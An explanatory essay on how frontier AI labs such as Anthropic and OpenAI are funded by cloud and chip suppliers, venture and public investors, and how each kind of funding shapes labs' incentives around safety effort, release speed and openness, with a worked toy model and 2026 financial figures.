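# Who Pays for Frontier AI, and How the Money Shapes Safety Incentives

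## What frontier AI costs, and three meanings of paying for it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains models at or near that level. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To train a model, a lab runs huge quantities of text, code and images through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers. The lab then runs the finished model on more chips to answer each query. In the field, "compute" refers to the chips, the data centers that house them and the time spent running them.

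Frontier AI usually costs a lab more than it earns from customers. Investors, lenders, chip and cloud companies, and governments cover the difference. People disagree about which of these funders matters most, and about whether their money makes a lab more careful or less. The answers matter because a dangerous model could harm many people who neither own the lab nor buy from it.

### Where the money goes

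Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most recent figures. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document the US securities regulator requires before a company sells shares to the public, and a week later it added results for July to September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of that, or 56 percent. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff costs were $1.7 billion, about 10 percent, mostly paid in shares rather than cash. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' gifts to charity.

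That leaves about $3.9 billion, some of which is probably commission. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a share of the price, and Anthropic books that share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

The compute figure combines training with serving customers. The most recent split available is for 2025 and comes from Epoch AI, a research group that worked from press reports. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's costs that year were $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for compute to serve users, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The $2.7 billion is an inference from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, which would leave 60 percent of the $4.5 billion in sales as the cost of serving users. Epoch calls its Anthropic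 estimates somewhat speculative, though the revenue figure is close to the $4.6 billion that the S-1 later reported for 2025.

None of these figures lists data costs separately. Labs license text and pay people to write and grade examples, and these costs are presumably included under research or "other".

A lab has to pay for training before it knows whether the model will sell, while serving costs come later and rise with use, which users pay for. A lab with few customers therefore depends almost entirely on outside funding. Z.ai, a Chinese lab that had to publish its accounts when it listed its shares, spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, only about 3 percent of it on serving users, and had revenue of $27 million, according to Epoch.

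### The kinds of money

Revenue is the simplest kind of funding. Customers pay for what they use or for a subscription, and the lab owes them only the service.

Equity is money raised by selling shares. The lab never has to pay it back, but the buyers own part of the company and profit only if the shares gain value or pay dividends. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). With debt, the lender is owed a fixed return on fixed dates, however well or badly the lab does. Convertible notes are loans that turn into shares, and they can make a lab's accounts look alarming. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that $94.3 billion of it came from such notes and similar contracts. The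 shares Anthropic owed its investors had become more valuable, which accounting rules treat as a loss even though no cash was paid.

Leased compute is funding in the form of machines. Someone else buys the chips and the lab pays rent, so the lab can use billions of dollars of equipment without first raising the money to buy it. The buyer may itself borrow the money. In an October 2026 deal, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom carries much of the risk. Dina writes that it will absorb losses on the $63 billion arrangement if Anthropic defaults.

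Contracts and grants make up the rest. Under a contract, an agency or company pays for a particular piece of work. With a grant, a funder supports research without buying a product or a share.

News coverage relies heavily on funding rounds, which show only part of the money going into AI. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts worldwide venture capital for AI firms at $258.7 billion in 2025. It also cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment of every kind in the European Union alone may have reached €294 billion in 2023, more than twice that year's worldwide AI venture capital. Much of the difference is money that companies and governments spend internally. A lab inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, has no funding rounds to report.

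### Three meanings of "who pays"

A lab's payer can be whoever supplies the gross inflow, meaning the money the lab receives. It can also be whoever bears the final cost after every sale, repayment and loss, or the pivotal funder, the one whose withdrawal would force the lab to change its plans. These can easily be three different parties.

In a hypothetical case, a chip supplier buys $10 billion of shares in a lab. The lab spends $9 billion of the money on the supplier's compute, which costs the supplier $5 billion to provide.

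The gross inflow is $10 billion, all of it from the supplier, and that is the number that would appear in a headline. The supplier paid out $10 billion, got $9 billion back and spent $5 billion on providing the compute, so it has $6 billion less cash. Of that, $5 billion went on chips, electricity, wages and other real resources, and the lab still holds $1 billion. The supplier can report $9 billion of sales and $4 billion of gross profit, although the customer was spending the supplier's own money. This arrangement, in which a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, is called circular financing.

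If the lab fails and its shares become worthless, the supplier's shareholders bear the $6 billion cost. If the supplier sells its shares in the lab to the public for $6 billion or more, the new shareholders take over the cost and hope that the lab's customers will cover it. The supplier breaks even when its "$10 billion" stake is worth only $6 billion.

Even the $6 billion figure ignores what the supplier would otherwise have done with the machines. If other customers would have paid the same $9 billion, the supplier also gave up $4 billion in profit, so the deal cost it the full $10 billion. If the machines would have sat idle, with the $5 billion spent either way, the supplier would have been down $5 billion without the deal and is down $6 billion with it. Its stake in the lab then cost it $1 billion. The same announced deal can therefore cost a supplier far more during a chip shortage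 than during a glut.

We can't tell from this arithmetic which funder was pivotal. If three other investors had offered the lab $10 billion on the same terms, the supplier's money was replaceable and withdrawing it would have changed little. The supplier was pivotal if no one else could deliver enough chips that year, even if it had invested nothing. A bank with a modest loan can also be pivotal if its withdrawal would cause other lenders to withdraw.

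Real labs show the same gaps. OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its investors, $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs, according to audited documents seen by Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. At Anthropic, the inflow and the cost differ because investors supplied most of the inflow and the lab has spent little of it so far. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

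### A simple model of a safety incentive

A safety incentive is anything that changes how much a lab gains or loses by taking more care. A small model helps to keep the parts separate. Let *s* be the lab's safety effort: testing, safeguards, security, research on making models behave. The lab picks the *s* that makes this sum as large as possible:

R(*s*) − p(*s*)L − C(*s*) − D(*s*)

R(*s*) is trust revenue, the extra sales a lab wins because customers think its models are safe. p(*s*) is the chance of a serious accident, which falls as effort rises, and L is the part of the damage the lab itself would bear. C(*s*) is the direct cost of the effort. D(*s*) is the cost of delay, meaning the sales and the lead over rivals that a lab loses while testing.

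In this made-up example, each unit of effort costs $1 billion directly and another $0.5 billion in delay, and brings in $0.5 billion of trust revenue, so its net price is $1 billion. With *s* units of effort, the chance of an accident is 10 percent divided by (1 + *s*), which is 10 percent with no effort, 5 percent with one unit, and 1 percent with nine. An accident does $1,000 billion of damage. The lab bears the first $40 billion, which bankrupts it, and the public bears the other $960 billion.

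| Safety effort | Chance of accident | Trust revenue | Lab's expected loss | Direct cost | Cost of delay | Lab's total | Total if the lab bore all the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | −100.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | **−3.0** | −51.0 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −3.3 | −35.3 |
| 9 | 1% | 4.5 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 4.5 | −9.4 | **−19.0** |

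*Invented figures, in billions of dollars except for effort and chance. Bold marks the best choice in each of the last two columns.*

The lab does best with one unit, which leaves a 5 percent chance of disaster. A lab that had to cover all the damage would buy nine units, cutting the chance to 1 percent. (In general, the best effort is the square root of 0.1L/k, minus 1, where k is the net price of a unit. With k at 1, an L of 40 gives 1 and an L of 1,000 gives 9.) Going from one unit to nine has a net price of $8 billion and cuts the expected damage from $50 billion to $10 billion. That is well worth the money for the world, but not for the lab, whose own expected loss falls by only $1.6 billion. The gap comes entirely from who bears the loss, since no one in this example is reckless or badly informed.

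A funder can move the lab's choice by changing any of five terms.

If customers cared enough about safety to raise trust revenue from $0.5 billion to $1.25 billion a unit, the lab would choose three units instead of one. Raising the lab's share of the loss from $40 billion to $160 billion would have the same effect. That share is limited because a company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance. Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance coverage, according to the summary of its prospectus in *Anthropic*, by the research firm Sacra.

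Accidents may come late, and shareholders who plan to sell in two years have little reason to care about a loss in year five. If only a quarter of the lab's $40 billion falls within their time horizon, and the lab follows their wishes, it makes no safety effort. Raising the cost of delay from $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion a unit also reduces effort to zero. The cost of delay depends on the form of the funding as well as the amount. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that must pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. Tully found that about 70 percent of the big compute deals in the October filing, by value, were non-cancellable. A lab with such commitments that holds a model back for a month can lose a month's sales while still paying for the compute.

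The last term is the size of the budget. A lab with half a billion dollars to spare can make only half a unit of effort, even if it wants to make more. Money from almost any source raises that limit, which is why a funder can increase both safety spending and deployment pressure (anything that makes a lab worse off for delaying or restricting a release).

Nobody knows p(*s*) for a real lab, and the model ignores that some trust revenue is taken from a rival, which is no gain to society. It also assumes that managers care only about the lab's own money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In the model, managers who gave the public's losses even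 one-eighth of the weight they gave the lab's would choose three units rather than one. But we can't tell from a lab's legal form what weight its managers actually use, so we have to look at what the lab does.

Three outcomes are worth comparing across funders. Openness is how much a lab lets outsiders see and use. It ranges from published research and risk reports to open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run. Openness has mixed effects on safety, since outsiders can find flaws in an open model but no one can recall it. Release speed is how soon a lab releases a finished model, and how readily it delays or restricts one that looks dangerous. Safety spending is the money, staff and compute that a lab devotes to finding, reducing or containing the harm a model could do. It is the closest proxy for *s* that outsiders might be able to measure, but none of the cost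 breakdowns above lists it separately.

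## The case that cloud and chip companies pay

One common view is that the companies that sell compute pay for frontier AI, mainly out of self-interest. A lab needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and data centers. Only a few companies can supply that much, and most of them are rich enough to help the lab pay. They invest because a well-funded lab becomes a large customer. On this view, the suppliers can also set the terms on which the lab works, because it can't easily go elsewhere.

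The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, has argued for years that relying on a few companies for compute gives those companies power over AI as a whole. Competition authorities share some of this concern. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined the partnerships between cloud companies and labs in a 2025 report.

Business writers usually make a narrower claim, about motive. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, calls Amazon's investment in OpenAI "a strategic move to trade capital for AI compute demand and cloud growth". (AWS is Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business.) Others make the same claim about Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, quotes the equity analyst James Kisner as saying that a "really cynical"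 observer could accuse Nvidia's managers of "just generating their own demand". IEEE ComSoc (2026), in *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*, goes further and asks whether the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could end the deals that have sustained the boom.

### What the cloud companies spend

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers, and Meta builds on a similar scale. The strongest evidence that such companies pay for frontier AI is the size of their capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The four spent just over $200 billion in total in 2024 (Goldman, 2026). *Big Tech's $400 Billion AI Spending Spree Drives Valuations to New Highs* (Winkler, Rattner and Herrera) reports that they were on course to spend nearly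 $400 billion in 2025.

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) took these figures from the companies' earnings releases and calls in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, and counted up to $88 billion more from SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI. Some of the plans grew during the year. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet would spend nearly $185 billion, double its 2025 spending. The top of its current range is about $20 billion higher.

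The companies have also promised a great deal of future spending. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, cites a Bloomberg count showing that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed $1.3 trillion to leases that have yet to begin and $1.9 trillion to other orders. Alphabet has more than $1 trillion of commitments, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta has more than $800 billion. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a similar total from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which found about $3 trillion of commitments at seven companies, including Nvidia, that don't yet appear on their balance sheets, and another $770 billion of debts and leases that do.

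None of these totals measures the cost of developing frontier AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The same data centers also run ordinary cloud services, advertising and search. The $3 trillion includes orders for things like hardware and content deals, as well as some 30-year leases, and each company reports its commitments differently. Adding the $3 trillion to the $740 billion could also count some money twice, because a company may both order and pay for equipment this year.

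OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were about $34 billion and Anthropic's about $10 billion, together about 11 percent of the four big spenders' total for that year. The comparison is rough, and the real share of frontier work must be higher, because Google and Meta have their own labs and a data center built in 2025 will serve labs for years. But even if the share were three times as large, most of the money would go to something else.

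Most of the money Amazon puts into AI infrastructure comes from shoppers, advertisers and cloud customers. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash over twelve months, and that its free cash flow (what remains after capital spending) was minus $42.4 billion. Its operations therefore covered about 80 percent of its spending on property and equipment, and the rest came from savings, borrowing or other sources. Amazon's shareholders bear the cost in the meantime, because the company could have paid that cash out to them.

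### OpenAI's $122 billion round

Besides their own capital expenditure, suppliers also invest directly in labs. The best single example is the funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported $122 billion of "committed capital" at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, which together make up 90 percent of the round.

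However, $35 billion of Amazon's money was a contingent commitment, due only if OpenAI first sold shares to the public or reached a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that sum, the round was worth $87 billion.

| Investor | Amount ($bn) | Share of $122bn | Share without the contingent $35bn |
|---|---|---|---|
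| Amazon | 50, of which 35 contingent | 41% | 17% |
| Nvidia | 30 | 25% | 34% |
| SoftBank | 30 | 25% | 34% |
| All others | 12 | 10% | 14% |
| *Amazon and Nvidia together* | *80, of which 35 contingent* | *66%* | *52%* |

*Shares calculated from the reported amounts. They may not add to 100 because of rounding.*

SoftBank is better seen as an investor than as a hyperscaler. OpenAI lists it as a data center partner, but it does not run one of the big clouds. Cloud and chip companies, not counting SoftBank, supplied about two-thirds of the round and about half of the money that came without conditions. The true figures are slightly higher because Microsoft also invested an amount that OpenAI did not disclose. Amazon was the only hyperscaler with a disclosed amount, and its share was 41 percent if the contingent money is counted and 17 percent if it is not.

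Amazon eventually paid the full $50 billion, although OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor reached the milestone. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary by 张 of Financial Times reporting, links the timing to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft had held close to exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud services, and had considered legal action over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. In April 2026 the two companies renegotiated their contract, which allowed AWS to sell to OpenAI. Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after that change. The last of the money arrived at the end of July, leaving Amazon with about 5 percent of OpenAI.

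This is good evidence for the claim about motive. Amazon gave up both its formal conditions, but it waited until it could sell OpenAI its services. An investor that cared only about the value of the shares would have had less reason to wait.

The round is weaker evidence that OpenAI needed its suppliers' money. About two dozen other named investors, along with individuals who put in more than $3 billion, together supplied only $12 billion. They may have been unable to replace the $80 billion from Amazon and Nvidia, or OpenAI may have turned down other money because it preferred investors who could deliver chips. The published figures don't show which.

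### One circular deal, step by step

The OpenAI round was also circular. OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026). The industry measures large data centers by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. These deals are new, and the Trainium capacity only begins to arrive in 2027. Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is older, so we can trace most of the money's path from Amazon to Anthropic and back.

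Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in about $8 billion by early 2026, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). It invested through convertible notes. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), citing Amazon's filing, reports that some of these notes became non-voting preferred stock in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon bought another $10 billion of such stock between April and June, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026). That brought its total to $18 billion, out of a promised maximum of $33 billion.

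Anthropic then agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon said in its first-quarter results that the deal would give Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity.

Anthropic pays Amazon as it uses the machines, and Amazon books the payments as AWS revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, the $100 billion contract would bring in $10 billion a year, about 5 percent of AWS's current annual revenue rate of $184 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, a margin of 39 percent. At that margin, the contract would earn Amazon about $39 billion, more than the maximum it has promised to invest in Anthropic. Amazon could recover its money even if its Anthropic shares became worthless. This calculation is generous, since margins may be lower on AI chips than on older cloud services, and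 most of the profit would arrive years after the investment.

The last step is that the stake rises in value. In an April filing, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $74.2 billion, after investing about $8 billion. New investors had just bought Anthropic shares at a $380 billion valuation, and accounting rules let Amazon mark up its holdings to match. It booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic for the first quarter. For the second, Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic, whose valuation had by then reached $965 billion. By comparison, AWS's operating profit that quarter was $16.6 billion.

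None of these gains is cash, and Amazon will not have the money until it sells shares. They would reverse if Anthropic's value fell.

Google has done similarly well. According to court documents, it owns about 14 percent of Anthropic and is contractually limited to 15 percent. Nolan valued the stake at roughly $135 billion in June. In April, Google pledged up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion at once and $30 billion if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Google also competes directly with Anthropic through Google DeepMind. People in finance call such a company a strategic investor, meaning that it also sells to, buys from or competes with the company it invests in.

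Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion and Anthropic sends every dollar back, at least $67 billion of the promised $100 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. The Amazon case therefore doesn't support what critics often imply, that the revenue in such deals is fake because the supplier is paying itself. Amazon's money does help to start the spending, and it may win the contract.

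Nvidia's figures support the same conclusion. The company spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier. Its revenue in the last three of those months was $115.8 billion. Even if every dollar spent on stock had come back as chip orders, those orders would have equaled only about half of that quarter's revenue.

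Besides buying stock in its customers, Nvidia supports them by guaranteeing other companies' obligations. These guarantees total $118 billion, including $105 billion for a single data center project in Ohio. A guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails to pay, so it can support a lot of construction without appearing as spending. Broadcom's promise to absorb losses on Anthropic's chip leases works much the same way. Any hidden danger in the circular financing is more likely to come from these commitments than from the widely reported investments.

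### What a supplier's money might do to a lab's caution

A supplier earns more when a lab uses more compute. Much of that use comes from serving customers, so holding back a model may reduce the supplier's sales. Non-cancellable contracts reduce this risk, but the supplier still wants the lab to grow and sign a larger contract next time, and the supplier's stake rises in value with the lab. In the simple model of a lab's incentives, this kind of funder adds to the cost of delay.

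A supplier's commercial interest conflicts with the public's interest mostly over delay. The supplier has no reason to care what its compute is used for. A lab that uses a tenth of its chips to test models for dangerous behavior pays the same rent on them as a lab that uses them all to answer queries. Some safety work also needs a lot of compute, and that work could serve both interests.

The conditions attached to investments seem to me^ to be the clearest case of pressure.

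Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI was contingent on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a milestone, which gave OpenAI a reason to do one of them sooner. Engadget relays reports that the milestone was artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Amazon paid without waiting for either condition to be met, so OpenAI never had to hurry to get the money. Google's $30 billion for Anthropic also depends on milestones, and such a term would put more pressure on a lab short of cash than on a rich one.

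Suppliers may also be more patient than other investors. A company with large profits elsewhere can wait years for a return, so it has less need to push a lab to release early. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has compared the current spending to the early years of AWS, when the company built for years before demand caught up, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* (2026). But the original AWS cost a fraction as much. Of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez looked at, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Suppliers that are patient because they have spare cash are likely to become less patient as that cash runs down.

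A supplier with a reputation to protect could instead push a lab to be careful. Amazon has a strong reason to want Anthropic to be careful, because it sells Claude to its own business customers and would lose a stake worth perhaps $135 billion to $160 billion, on Nolan's June estimate, if an accident destroyed Anthropic. But Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, also offers models from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese labs Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so customers who gave up on one lab after an accident could switch to another without leaving Amazon. Amazon probably has more to fear from an accident bad enough to turn customers or regulators against AI in general, because its compute sales and the value of its stakes would then fall together, a position that Kisner, speaking of Nvidia, calls "double exposed".

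There is little public evidence that suppliers act on any of these interests. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts in November that the company looks closely at customers before helping to finance their data centers. Kress listed the strength of the customer's plans and what the data center would need. A lender would check the same things, and a lab could do well on both while being careless about its models.

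### Labs with several suppliers

The main objection to this argument is that the leading labs no longer depend on one supplier. OpenAI lists five cloud providers (Microsoft, Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud) and chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and it is developing its own chip with Broadcom. Anthropic's investors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies compete with one another. Amazon wants labs to use its Trainium chips to take business from Nvidia and from Google's chips, and a lab that can credibly threaten to switch suppliers can ask for better terms.

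OpenAI's break with exclusivity supports this reply. Microsoft had a contract and a large stake, and might have sued, but OpenAI still got out of the arrangement and collected $50 billion from one of Microsoft's main competitors.

But a lab has less choice than its number of suppliers suggests. OpenAI says that its training fleet and most of the machines that serve its users still run on Nvidia chips, so several of its cloud providers may be renting it the same company's hardware. Compute is also scarce. Jassy said in October that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon could install it. While the shortage lasts, a lab that loses one large supplier may not find another with enough spare capacity, even if its contracts allow it to switch. Some narrower exclusive arrangements also remain. AWS is the only outside cloud company that may distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform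 for running AI agents in businesses.

Competition among suppliers also has a drawback for safety that its defenders tend to leave out. A lab that can replace any supplier can ignore demands for more testing as easily as demands for faster releases. A sole supplier could in principle refuse to run a model it thought dangerous. With five clouds bidding for the work, such a refusal would mostly send the lab to a competitor, unless the suppliers agreed on a common standard or a government imposed one.

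## The case that investors seeking returns pay

Many people think frontier AI labs get most of their money from investors who want a financial return: venture funds, hedge funds, lenders and, more recently, public shareholders. On this view, investors value a lab at far more than its current profits could justify because they expect it to grow. If the lab stops to test a model, its share price could fall, making it harder to raise the next round of funding.

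This pressure could work even if most investors mean well. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid harming the public, and a bidder who cares only about profit offers slightly more than the current share price. Each small shareholder may prefer the careful company, but knows that one sale won't decide the outcome, and so accepts the offer. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process "amoral drift". A 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and warns that their unusual legal structures may not prevent it.

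Some lab staff agree. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They did not think special corporate structures would be enough to change this.

Investors reply that caution can be profitable. Businesses buy from labs they trust, and a fund that plans to hold its shares for ten years has to worry about accidents that a short-term trader can ignore. When Anthropic (2026) announced its May funding round, Neil Mehta of Greenoaks, one of the lead investors, said that the lab's culture, mission and commercial momentum reinforced each other. This is weak evidence on its own, because investors rarely criticize a company when they announce an investment in it.

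### What venture capital totals count

Venture capital is money invested in young private companies. AI firms received 61 percent of it in 2025, or $258.7 billion of $427.1 billion, according to the OECD. Their share was 30 percent in 2022.

AI's share of startup funding grew largely because funding for other startups fell, from more than $540 billion in 2021 to $168 billion in 2025. In 2021, AI firms received $257.3 billion out of a total of more than $800 billion. That was almost as much as they received in 2025, although their funding halved by 2023 before recovering.

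Much of the AI money did not go to labs. Firms in infrastructure and hosting received $109.3 billion in 2025, while firms that the OECD classes as generative AI received $35.3 billion. The second figure can't include all the money for model developers, because OpenAI alone agreed to a $40 billion round that year. The data must put some labs in other categories or count their rounds differently.

Startups worldwide raised a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026, Riley reported in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). OpenAI's $122 billion round and Anthropic's rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion made up $217 billion of that, or 43 percent.

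No lab raised a round of that size in the third quarter. KPMG counted $170.9 billion of venture capital worldwide, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). A separate count in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) put AI's share of the quarter's funding at almost two-thirds. Among the labs, Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion and the French company Mistral about $3.5 billion, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report on US venture investing, *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026).

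Huxiu puts worldwide venture funding for the first nine months at $679 billion. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts it at $698 billion and reports that AI companies received 82.7 percent of the $515.8 billion invested in the US. That is about $427 billion in nine months, as much as the OECD counted for all startups worldwide in 2025. The comparison is rough because Dominguez and the OECD use different databases.

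All these totals include money from companies and governments. The OECD's figures come from the data firm Preqin, which defines venture capital by the kind of business that receives it. Money from Amazon or a sovereign wealth fund therefore counts as venture capital if it goes to a startup.

Other statistics overstate how much corporate investors contribute. Huxiu reports that they accounted for 87.9 percent of the value of US venture deals in AI, but this figure probably includes the full value of every round that a corporate investor joined. Cloud companies supplied $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round, or 23 percent, yet that method would count all $65 billion as corporate.

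A list of who invested in the biggest rounds is more informative. Amazon and Nvidia invested $80 billion in OpenAI, and the cloud companies invested $15 billion in Anthropic. Suppliers therefore provided at least 44 percent of the $217 billion the two labs raised in those rounds. Investors who mainly wanted a return provided less than the remaining 56 percent, because that share also includes state funds and undisclosed amounts from several chip companies.

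### How Anthropic raised $213 billion in 2026

Anthropic's fundraising is the best evidence that investors seeking returns pay for frontier AI. The investment firm Coatue and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC led its Series G funding round in February, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Investors in the Series H round in May included hedge funds, the trading firm Jane Street, and managers of ordinary people's savings, such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. That round also included $15 billion that the cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon.

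Four days later, Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1. The plan in early November was to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise up to $64.4 billion. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders instead sold 980 million at $83. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reported proceeds of $81 billion. The banks managing the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that, so nearly all of it was new money for the lab.

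Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price.

| Source of money | Month (2026) | Received by Anthropic ($bn) | Company valuation ($bn) | Known supplier money ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series G | February | 30.0 | 380 | not disclosed |
| Series H | May | 65.0 | 965 | 15.0 |
| Public offering | November | 91.6 | about 1,500 | – |
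| Private sale | November | 26.0 | about 1,500 | 26.0 |
| *Total* | | *212.6* | | *41.0* |

*Amounts before fees. Nvidia and Microsoft joined Series G, and three memory-chip makers joined Series H, for undisclosed sums.*

Suppliers are known to have provided 19 percent of the total, but about two-thirds of OpenAI's March round. Labs therefore vary a lot in how much they depend on financial investors.

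The only comparable share sale was SpaceX's in June. It initially raised $75 billion, and $85.7 billion in total after the banks used their option to buy more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX owns xAI but also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, so only part of that money can have been for AI. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility of three US listings above $1 trillion during the year. There have been two so far, and OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027.

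Anthropic did not need the November money to keep running. It already had $131 billion on hand, and Mowshowitz calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But it has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months, according to Ortutay. Its cash and the new money together would cover a little over a quarter of the $900 billion. Without investors, Anthropic could probably have kept serving its existing customers, but it would have had trouble persuading suppliers to build so much for it in advance.

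### Do shareholders punish delay?

Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter sales. Shareholders who pay that much need sales to keep growing quickly. Revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Growth of 47 percent in three months would be fast for most companies, but Mowshowitz says that it was "not good growth", and that traders on prediction markets cut their estimates of Anthropic's value by about 4 percent.

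Investors also seem to dislike the prospect of outside limits on AI. On November 5 the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, had its worst day in 19 months. The Straits Times attributes the fall to fears that Democrats, after their gains in the US midterm elections, would scrutinize AI more closely, particularly data centers.

If investors want a return of 15 percent a year, delaying all of a company's future profits by one month lowers its value today by about 1.2 percent. For Anthropic, that would be roughly $17 billion. Holding back a single model would not usually delay all of the lab's profits, but it could cost even more if customers switched permanently to a rival.

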